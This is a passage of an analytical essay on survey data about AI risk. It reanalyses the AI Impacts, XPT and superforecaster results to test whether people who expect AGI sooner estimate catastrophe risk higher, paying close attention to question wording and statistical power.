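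With a conditional risk question and a cutoff of 25%, the early optimists and the late pessimists fall off the expected diagonal, so the off-diagonal share is 50%. If the question instead asks about risk by 2100, the late pessimists answer 20%, which counts as low under the same cutoff. They join Bernard on the expected diagonal, and the off-diagonal share drops to 25%. The drop looks like evidence that short timelines make people think AGI is dangerous, though in this example they don't. A median split would still count the late pessimists as high-risk here, since 20% is above the sample's median, but it might not if timelines were more spread out.

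The cap applies only to catastrophes that need AGI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a much lower bar in a study of 272 experts, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to reach that level if current trends continued, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the deadline as 2030. A wave of cyberattacks could do $100 billion of damage without AGI, so a person who expects AGI in 2085 can easily give a high answer to such a question. Counting that person as a long-timeline pessimist would be misleading, because the timeline and risk estimates are about different technologies.

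### Which outcome counts as a catastrophe

AI Impacts' open-ended question combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, while other surveys cover extinction alone. This difference can change whether a respondent counts as an optimist or a pessimist. For example, someone might see a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 25% chance that it permanently takes control of the future from humanity but leaves people alive. That person would be an optimist on the extinction question, at 2%, and a pessimist on the combined question, at 27%.

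The phrase "extremely bad" in the conditional question is even vaguer. The question gives extinction only as an example, so a respondent could also have a permanent dictatorship in mind. Grace and colleagues thought most people meant extinction or disempowerment, because the medians are close to those of the questions that name these outcomes. The rest of the distribution fits less well, since 38% gave 10% or more to "extremely bad" outcomes, compared with between 41% and 51% when the question named extinction and disempowerment.

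A question about whether AI will do more good than harm is also a poor substitute for a risk estimate. Someone can think AI will probably cure most diseases and still see a one-in-ten chance that it ends in extinction. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But 48.4% of those respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is about a third of the whole sample. Classifying researchers by their overall outlook makes 68% of them optimists, while a risk cutoff of 5% makes 42% of them optimists.

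### One person's dates and many people's dates

The preparation argument is about how the risk changes if AGI comes later. McAleese complained that most earlier research had tried to predict the arrival date and had paid less attention to how that date affects the risk. To measure someone's view on this, a survey has to ask the same person about the risk under different arrival dates. An off-diagonal count instead compares people who expect different dates and may also disagree about everything else.

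*Forecasting thread* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two forums where people discuss AI risk, varied the date. The user elifland knew of no earlier survey that had done so, and asked readers for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. About forty accounts answered for each period. The table gives elifland's own figures and the participants' median answers, calculated from the individual votes. (One person voted twice by accident, which hardly affects the medians.)

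| AGI arrives | elifland: chance of arrival | elifland: risk given arrival | Product | Participants' median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 87% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | about 74% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 65% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | about 46% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 34% |

The products add up to 50.45%, which is elifland's overall risk estimate. Nearly everyone else's risk estimates also fell with later AGI arrival dates, though at least two participants gave a higher figure for the latest dates than for the earliest. The thread's questions didn't define AGI, and one reader asked what definition elifland was using.

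Within this group, the preparation argument had a lot of support, but people disagreed widely about the risk for any single period. For an arrival between 2040 and 2060, their estimates ran from 2% to 87%. One participant's estimate fell from 7% for the earliest period to 4% for the latest, and another's fell from 90% to 55%, so both thought delay would help. If the first expected AGI immediately and the second expected it after 2060, the first would still be a clear short-timeline optimist and the second a clear long-timeline pessimist. In 2022, elifland was already close to being a long-timeline pessimist, and counts as one with a cutoff of 2045, because elifland's arrival probabilities imply a timeline of around 2050. Being certain that AGI would come after 2060 would have lowered elifland's risk estimate only to 45%.

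Imagining a late arrival of AGI is also different from expecting one. A participant with short timelines noted that his risk estimates for the later periods were higher than he had expected. To picture AGI arriving in 2042, he had to include some odd histories, such as a frightening accident in 2025 followed by a fifteen-year ban that ended when North Korea built AGI. By then computing power would be cheap and progress might be very fast. If he had believed, as some other forecasters did, that AGI was simply hard to build, his overall risk estimate would have been below 50%. His answers for late dates therefore don't show what he would say if he expected AGI to arrive late. The same caution applies to the XPT's conditional forecasts and to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a 2026 survey that asked forecasters to consider specific scenarios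 for AI progress.

A rough calculation shows how weak the link across people can be when every one of them thinks delay helps. Suppose each year of delay lowers everyone's risk by *b* percentage points, and that how dangerous a person thinks AGI would be at any given date is unrelated to when they expect it. Let *T* be the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of people's timelines, in years, and *D* the standard deviation of their risk estimates for the same date, in points. If a person's overall risk is roughly their risk at their own timeline, the correlation between earliness and risk is:

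> r = bT / √((bT)² + D²)

In the thread, *D* was about 22 points for arrivals between 2040 and 2060. The participants didn't give their timelines, so I assume *T* is 15 years. The median risk fell by about 1.2 points a year between the midpoints of 2025–2030 and 2040–2060, which gives a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for a median split, 28% of people would then be exceptions. elifland's own risk fell by only about 0.4 points a year. If everyone's fell at that rate, the correlation would be 0.29 and 41% of people would be exceptions, not far from the 50% expected if timelines and risk were unrelated.

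The result depends heavily on how much timelines vary. If they were spread twice as widely, the steeper slope would leave only 17% as exceptions. The people in the thread were also self-selected forum users, most of them very worried about AI, so their slope may be very different from that of AI researchers in general.

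## Counting the exceptions in the AI Impacts surveys

The people in elifland's thread had chosen to join a discussion about AI catastrophe. AI Impacts sends its survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), to a much broader group, researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Few of them study the dangers of AI closely. In 2023, only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, according to Grace and colleagues.

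| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences | 352 |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
| October 2023 | The 2022 authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, three more conferences and a journal | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |

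The 2024 total comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on that round. The wider invitation in 2023 probably has little effect on comparisons with earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions that closely matched those of the full sample.

Respondent-level data are public. Grace and colleagues posted the anonymised answers behind their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds on the Open Science Framework, a research archive. Adamczewski included the source data for his 2023 reanalysis with his open-source code. The 2023 round is better for counting exceptions because it has almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 round.

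### Who answered both questions

In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. Every participant also received the conditional question about HLMI's long-run impact, and 2,704 answered it. Each participant then received one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. The first is the open-ended question about extinction or disempowerment, the second names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the third adds "within the next 100 years" to the first.

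If the survey software assigned the HLMI question and the extinction wording independently, the number of people who answered both HLMI and the first wording should be about:

> 1,714 × 1,321 / 2,778 ≈ 815

The same calculation works for the other risk questions. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error if half the people in the overlap were exceptions.

| Risk question | Answers | Expected overlap with HLMI dates | Possible overlap | Margin |
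|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 1,668 | 1,640–1,714 | ±2.4 points |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 815 | 257–1,321 | ±3.4 points |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 408 | 0–661 | ±4.9 points |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 404 | 0–655 | ±4.9 points |

The ranges of possible overlap are Fréchet bounds, so they don't depend on how the software assigned the questions. For the first extinction wording, the overlap could be well above or below 815. Counting the rows in the file that contain both answers would give the actual number.

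The conditional question avoids this problem because at least 1,640 people answered both it and the HLMI question, however the randomisation worked. That is easily enough pairs to distinguish the 50% share expected by chance from the 42% share expected with a correlation of 0.25. Counting separately for the two formats in which people gave their dates would be safer, since the format alone shifts the dates by many years. Each half would then have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

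### Turning three answers into one timeline

Half the people who received the HLMI question gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Their timeline is the number of years they gave for 50%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI existing within 10, 20 and 40 years, so the analyst has to estimate when that chance reaches 50%.

Grace and colleagues fitted a *gamma distribution* to each person's three answers. This is a family of rising curves with two adjustable numbers: the shape *k*, which controls how long the chance stays low before it climbs, and the scale *θ*, which stretches the curve along the time axis. The chance of HLMI within *t* years is:

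> F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The fitting program adjusts *k* and *θ* to minimize the squared gaps between the person's three probabilities and the curve. The person's timeline is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

George, an invented respondent, gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 40. A curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 20 fits closely, giving 9%, 26% and 59%. It crosses 50% after about 34 years, so his timeline, counted from 2023, is 2057.

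A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In the worst examples he displayed, the curve always missed the 10% or the 90% answer and never the 50% one. This is little reassurance for an analyst who needs only the timeline, because those respondents had given a date for 50% directly and the curve isn't needed for them.

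The gamma curve is least reliable for people with late timelines in the half who gave probabilities for fixed dates. The median chance this half gave for HLMI within 40 years was 50%, so many of them never reached 50% at any date in the question. How far beyond 2063 their timelines fall depends on the shape of the gamma distribution. A median split avoids this problem by putting the cutoff for this half at 2063, so the analyst only needs to know whether each person gave at least a 50% chance by then. For the half who gave dates, the cutoff is 2043. The simplest version of the count therefore doesn't need gamma curves.

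Some respondents wrote that HLMI would never arrive. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, which doesn't distort a median split or a rank correlation but would badly distort an ordinary correlation. Even without the "never" answers, a few very large numbers can skew the results. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

### What the researchers said about risk

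The median answer was 5% for three of the four risk questions and 10% for the one about loss of control. The share of people who gave at least a 10% chance was 38% for "extremely bad" outcomes, 47% for the first extinction wording, 51% for loss of control and 41% for the next 100 years.

The median probability was 10% for extinction from loss of control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, although extinction from any one cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them combined. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one wording. The medians were the same in 2022. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes extinction easier to imagine. An analyst who pools the wordings and applies one cutoff would classify some people by the question they happened to get.

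AI Impacts wrote that the survey had "few confident optimists or pessimists". In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

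These percentages are enough to build a two-by-two table, though with general outlook in place of timelines. About 68% of respondents expected more good than bad, and 58% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Under 5% extremely bad | At least 5% extremely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good more likely than bad | 35% | 33% |
| Everyone else | 7% | 25% |

Respondents with a hopeful outlook tend to give low risk estimates, but 40% of the sample are exceptions to this pattern, compared with the 53% expected if the two were unrelated. Both variables come from the same five-part answer, so two separate questions about dates and risks could easily produce more exceptions.

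Changes between survey rounds provide little evidence about individuals, but they don't support the idea that timelines drive pessimism either. From 2022 to 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The means for the two extinction wordings that AI Impacts used in both years moved by about a percentage point or less, in opposite directions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016.

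### Heninger's spot check

Heninger's spot check of the 2022 data did look at individuals. Besides comparing the risk of extinction through loss of control with the chance of human-level AI within ten years, he compared two other pairs of answers:

1. the chance that technological progress becomes ten times faster within two years of human-level AI, against the year in which human-level AI reaches a 50% chance;
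2. the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, against the chance of human-level AI within 20 years.

Both of these pairs concern the speed of what follows human-level AI, and neither contains a risk estimate. Many people consider that speed part of the danger, but it isn't a catastrophe in itself. None of the three pairs looked correlated to him.

In the 2022 survey, 162 people answered the question about extinction from loss of control, and 461 of the 738 respondents gave usable answers about HLMI. Only about half of those 461 would have given the chance of HLMI within 10 years, because the other half gave dates. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, only about 50 people answered both the extinction question and the 10-year question, or perhaps 70 after allowing for respondents who dropped out before the end.

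With 50 people, a correlation has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.28. Even if Heninger had calculated a coefficient and found zero, the true correlation between earliness and risk could have been 0.28, which corresponds to an off-diagonal share of 41%. A strong link, such as a correlation of 0.7, would probably have been visible in his plot. His check is evidence that timelines don't explain *most* of the variation in risk estimates, at least among machine-learning researchers, but it can't distinguish a weak link from none.

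Heninger himself warned that a survey of machine-learning researchers was probably not relevant to his own question, which was about AI safety researchers.

### Bounds from the published totals

The published summaries of the 2023 survey give timelines and risk estimates separately. AI Impacts' results page reports each question in turn, and Adamczewski set the risk questions aside because he was interested only in timing. Without a cross-tabulation, these totals can only put bounds on the number of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists.

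Among people who gave dates, about 15% had timelines of 2030 or earlier, half had timelines of 2043 or earlier, and about 15% had timelines later than 2073, according to Adamczewski's percentiles. On the conditional risk question, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of less than 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. AI Impacts assigned the date format at random, so these risk figures should also hold roughly for the half of the sample that gave dates.

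| Group | Smallest share | Share by chance | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2043, risk under 10% | 12% | 31% | 50% |
| HLMI after 2043, risk 10% or more | 0% | 19% | 38% |
| HLMI by 2030, risk under 5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| HLMI after 2073, risk 10% or more | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| HLMI by 2030, risk under 25% | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| HLMI after 2073, risk 25% or more | 0% | 1.5% | 10% |

With the cutoffs in the first two rows, the off-diagonal share is between 12% and 88%. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but at least 12% of researchers expected HLMI by 2043 and put the risk under 10%.

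The stricter cutoffs are more informative. Only 15% of researchers have timelines after 2073, so at most 15% can combine one that late with a risk of 10% or more. People like David, who expects AGI in 2085 and puts the risk at 40%, are rarer. At most one researcher in ten is both that worried about HLMI and that sure it is far away, and if the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about one in 70. Among researchers who expected HLMI by 2030, at least a third put the risk below 25%, because too few researchers put it at 25% or more to fill that group.

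### The regional clue

Some of the published results connect timelines with risk, but only for groups. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. This group also gave significantly earlier dates than North American graduates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, so the gap isn't limited to one year. If early timelines make people fear AI, this group should be more worried.

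| Median answer in 2023 | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good long-run impact | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 5% |

On overall impact, the Asian graduates look like short-timeline optimists, giving higher chances to both kinds of good outcome and a lower chance to outcomes that are bad on balance. On the extinction questions, they look like Anna, with early dates and higher risk estimates. The groups do not differ on "extremely bad" outcomes. An advocate of the timeline-driven account could cite the last row, and a critic could cite the first three.

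The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. People tend to answer with round numbers, and when many answers are 5% or 10%, a small change can move the median from one to the other. If 51% of North American graduates and 49% of Asian graduates answered 5% or less, the medians could be 5% and 10% even though the two groups answered almost identically. It would be better to compare the share of each group above a fixed cutoff.

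A bigger problem is that group averages don't show how individuals pair their answers. Here are six invented researchers, three from each region:

| Region | Timeline | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 6% |
| A | 2040 | 10% |
| A | 2050 | 14% |
| B | 2041 | 1% |
| B | 2051 | 5% |
| B | 2061 | 9% |

Region A's median timeline is 11 years earlier than region B's, and its median risk estimate is 10% rather than 5%, the same gaps as in the real survey. Those gaps fit the timeline-driven account. But within each region, the people with later timelines are more worried, and a median split of all six people makes four of them exceptions. Inferring individual relationships from group averages is the *ecological fallacy*.

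The gaps between regions are small compared with the disagreements among individuals. Among respondents who gave dates, the middle 70% of timelines spanned 43 years, from 7 to 50 years away. The middle half of answers to the first wording of the extinction question spanned 19 percentage points. The regional gaps of 11 years and 5 percentage points leave most of that variation within regions. Asian and North American graduates also differ in much besides their timelines, including the news they read and the attitudes to technology they grew up with, so even a real difference in fear might have nothing to do with timelines.

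Experience gives a clue that points the other way, since risk estimates differ with experience while timelines apparently don't. AI Impacts reported that 48% of people with at least 20 years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Yet Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field on predicted HLMI dates. This is also a comparison of groups, so the same objection applies.

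### A test that the random wordings allow

If the file shows that people with earlier timelines give higher risk estimates, the cause might be the preparation argument, the general sense of doom that Heninger suspected, or the deadline in the risk question.

AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the groups who saw each one should hold much the same views. Only one wording has a deadline, "within the next 100 years", so comparing the groups can help isolate the deadline's effect. If deadlines produce the link, it should be strongest among people who saw that wording. If preparation or general doom produces it, it should appear with every wording.

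| Cause of the link | Conditional question | Extinction, no deadline | Extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | none | little or none | positive |
| Less time to prepare | positive | positive | positive |
| General sense of doom | positive | positive | positive |

The "little" in the first row allows for people who think AGI may never arrive. They should give lower answers even without a deadline.

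To run the test, the analyst would calculate the rank correlation between earliness and risk for each wording within each date format, then compare the results. The comparison can't distinguish preparation from general doom, because both predict the same results.

The comparison also has limited power. With about 400 people in the 100-year group and 815 in the group asked the same question without a deadline, the two correlations would have to differ by about 0.12 for an analyst to be confident that the gap wasn't due to chance. The real gap may well be smaller. About 85% of the people who gave dates thought HLMI had at least a 90% chance of arriving within 100 years, so doubts about whether it will arrive in time can lower their answers by only about a tenth. In the published results, 41% of people gave an answer of at least 10% with the deadline and 47% did without it, which also suggests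 a modest effect.

FAOL dates might show the effect better. The median answers were 70 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, compared with 20 and 50 years for HLMI, so a 100-year deadline excludes more of the expected arrivals. But only about 180 people would have given both an FAOL date and an answer to the 100-year wording, and the correlations would have to differ by about 0.18 to show the effect. Some people may also have given late FAOL dates because they expect a disaster first.

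A better version would also use the conditional question, which everyone received. For each person in the 100-year group, the analyst could compare the answer with a deadline to the same person's answer about "extremely bad" outcomes. If the deadline matters, the answer with a deadline should fall furthest below the other among people with late timelines. Comparing two answers from the same person removes much of the difference between generally gloomy and generally cheerful people, which is most of the noise in the simple version. Because the two questions differ in format and in the outcomes they cover, the analyst should look at how the gap changes with timelines, not its average size. The no-deadline group can serve as a control, since any pattern that also appears there can't come from the deadline.

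Heninger couldn't have run either version on the 2022 data, because AI Impacts added the 100-year wording only in 2023. Adamczewski had the necessary data but studied only the dates. Grace and colleagues compared average answers across the three wordings and found that the deadline makes little difference to the typical estimate.

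## Counting the exceptions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later panels

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had from June to October 2022 to work on their forecasts and debated them with one another, whereas AI Impacts' respondents filled in one questionnaire. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, though only some of the experts specialised in AI.

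Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, before the institute mixed the two groups. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for the long-run questions the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters also predicted the other participants' answers and scored higher the closer they came. Participants could also win prizes for good written explanations.

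For the risk question, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population to below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline answers with the institute, reported two questions that come close to asking for an AGI date. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The other was when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

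| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Date of the "advanced AI" system | 2060 | 2046 |

As a group, the AI experts gave earlier dates and higher risks than the superforecasters, which fits the expected pattern. But individuals varied enormously. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but at least one answered zero and another started the tournament at 21.9%. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median of only 0.088% for extinction by 2100.

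### How many people gave both answers

Nearly all the superforecasters seem to have given an extinction estimate, but most skipped the timeline questions. At most 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts gave a date for the advanced AI system, and only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. If all 43 also gave a risk estimate, the share who were short-timeline optimists or long-timeline pessimists would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

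The institute ran a survey with a better pair of questions after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. Respondents gave the probability of AGI by 2070, and the probability of human extinction if AGI did arrive by then. 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered each question. They were presumably the same people both times, which would reduce the margin to about 10 points. The second question also assumes AGI, so the deadline can't create much of a correlation between the two answers.

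Hadshar reports medians by group but doesn't cross-tabulate or correlate individuals' timelines and risk estimates. Based on the medians alone, the combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The institute has released the raw tournament data, so an analyst could at least count them in that smaller sample.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared individuals by how worried they were and found that those with strong fears about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If those fears came from expecting AGI within a few years, their short-range forecasts should have stood out too. The result is weaker evidence about moderately early timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2045 needn't expect anything unusual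 by 2025. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed if proved wrong.

The teams' written reasons give the timeline-driven account more support. One team reported that its optimists questioned whether AI would reach AGI at all and were less sure than its pessimists that it would develop quickly. One superforecaster guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become.

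Forecasters also gave reasons for low estimates that were unrelated to dates. Several teams argued that an AI would gain little by hunting down people on small islands or in isolated tribes, and the question counted only fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. A forecaster who expected AGI by 2030 and feared it would kill billions could therefore still count as a short-timeline optimist by this measure.

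### Whether timelines can produce an eightfold gap

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. To see how much of that gap could come from different timelines, suppose the two groups agree on how dangerous AGI is, and that AGI is dangerous only if it arrives before a certain date. The ratio between their risk estimates would then equal the ratio between the probabilities they give to AGI arriving by that date.

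| AGI is dangerous only if it arrives by | Superforecasters' chance | AI experts' chance | Ratio due to timelines | Ratio left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

Timelines can explain the whole gap only if both groups believe that AGI would be harmless if it arrived after 2030 and would have a more than 30% chance of causing extinction if it arrived before then. That combination of beliefs seems unlikely. The 9% also comes from just five people. Experts on all subjects, up to 15 of them, gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving by 2030, which is only three times the superforecasters' figure.

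The advanced AI dates lead to a similar conclusion. A 14-year difference would produce an eightfold gap only if the danger of AGI halved roughly every five years. In elifland's thread, where most people thought delay would help, the median risk fell by about 40% over 22 years.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the superforecasters made these forecasts before ChatGPT, and that some of their predictions about the growth of training compute have already proved wrong. That is a good reason not to rely on 2060 as a forecast, but it doesn't matter much for counting exceptions, because a mistaken timeline can still shape a person's fears. There is also no obvious case for dropping the weaker forecasters from the count, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that short-run accuracy wasn't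 consistently associated with any position on long-term risk.

### Assuming AGI by 2070

The survey after the tournament tested the role of timelines more directly by giving everyone the same arrival date. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that causes a similarly profound change. It also asked about *transformative AI*, defined by a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.

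| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 points |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 | 5 points |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 points |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 2 points |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 points |

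The first row shows tournament estimates only from people who answered the later survey, so these estimates differ slightly from the full tournament medians of 0.38% and 3%.

When told to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction this century, and the AI experts tripled theirs. This reduced the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from about nine to six. On a logarithmic scale, which suits comparisons of ratios, the assumption removed just under a fifth of the gap, but in percentage points the gap almost tripled. The ratio shrinks much further when the estimates cover the period to 2200, so some of the superforecasters' low numbers for this century probably reflect a belief that extinction would take a long time even after AGI.

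Some or all of the quadrupling may come from a change in the question's wording. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later one didn't name a cause, so respondents could include nuclear war or a pandemic. In the tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts, the same as their later answers assuming AGI. ChatGPT also came out while the survey was open, and respondents had no incentive to be accurate.

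The later survey's timelines were closer together than the tournament's. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and the median AI expert gave it 20%. (The 13% sits oddly beside a tournament median of 21% for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, but replacing all human labour is a much higher bar.)

Those figures allow a rough experiment in which the superforecasters adopt the experts' views. Of the superforecasters' 0.225%, the part that involves AGI by 2070 is 13% × 1% = 0.13%. The rest implies a risk of about 0.11% if AGI hasn't arrived by then. For the experts, the part that involves AGI by 2070 is 20% × 6% = 1.2%, and the rest implies a risk of about 1% if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

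| Timelines from | Conditional risks from | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Superforecasters | 0.225% |
| AI experts | Superforecasters | 0.29% |
| Superforecasters | AI experts | 1.65% |
| AI experts | AI experts | 2% |

The superforecasters' estimate hardly rises if we substitute the experts' timelines for theirs, but it rises most of the way to 2% if we substitute the experts' conditional risks. The calculation combines medians that may come from different people, and the problem with the wording affects it too. But either problem would have to be very large for timelines to be the main cause of the gap between the groups.

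This still doesn't show how individuals within each group pair their answers.

### Twenty-one superforecasters, one by one

Individual answers are public for a small set of superforecasters. In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 of them to assess an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Each gave the chance that, by 2070, it would be possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. Each also gave an overall chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by then.

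Eighteen of the 21 people gave a clear number for both timeline and risk. One of the other three put the risk at "20% or around 0%", which is hard to classify. Two vaguer answers, such as "less than 1%", can also be counted if the cutoff is 1%.

| Cutoffs | Early, low | Early, high | Late, low | Late, high | Off-diagonal share | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians (18 people) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 56% | 50% |
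| At least a 50% chance by 2070, risk of 1% (20 people) | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 40% | 58% |

Superforecasters with earlier timelines showed no sign of being more worried when split at the median, but some sign when split at the absolute cutoffs. All five people who put the risk at 1% or more thought the systems would probably be feasible by 2070, which would happen by chance about one time in 12. Eight people resembled Chitra, with an early timeline and a low risk estimate. Nobody resembled David, with a late timeline and a high risk estimate, although the 2070 deadline makes that combination especially difficult.

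The Spearman correlation between earliness and risk among the 18 is 0.37, which would normally correspond to an off-diagonal share of about 37%. The median split gives a higher share, but its 95% confidence interval of 34% to 75% includes 37%, so the two results don't conflict. The correlation could also easily be zero.

Dividing each person's risk estimate by their chance that the systems become feasible gives a rough conditional risk. The median split again produces ten exceptions, but the correlation falls to 0.11. Most of the apparent link may therefore come from the chance of arrival rather than a belief that early AI is more dangerous. Any errors in people's timeline answers would also artificially lower the correlation, because the calculation divides by those answers. With only 18 people, this is a hint at best, but it comes from individuals rather than group medians.

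### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants were about 20 percentage points apart on the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, although each group's median estimate of the chance of powerful AI by then was close to 90%.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by members of the effective altruism community.

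The institute recruited people from the two ends of the debate, so the share of exceptions among them can't represent any wider population. But the sceptics' median implies that at least six of the 11 gave powerful AI a 90% chance or more by 2100. If "early" means by 2100, which is generous, then at least 27% of the 22 participants were short-timeline optimists.

Most of those exceptions disappear if the timeline is instead the date when AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The sceptics' median date was about four centuries later than the concerned participants'. By this measure, the typical sceptic resembles Bernard, who combines a late date with a low estimate of risk, rather than Chitra.

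Rosenberg and colleagues listed how long AI would take to far exceed humans in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people even after AI could do most cognitive work. The timeline-driven account therefore fits much better here when it is based on *superintelligence* dates than on AGI dates. But a link with risk is partly built into the displacement question, because someone who thinks humans will keep control of very capable AI will give a late date for that reason.

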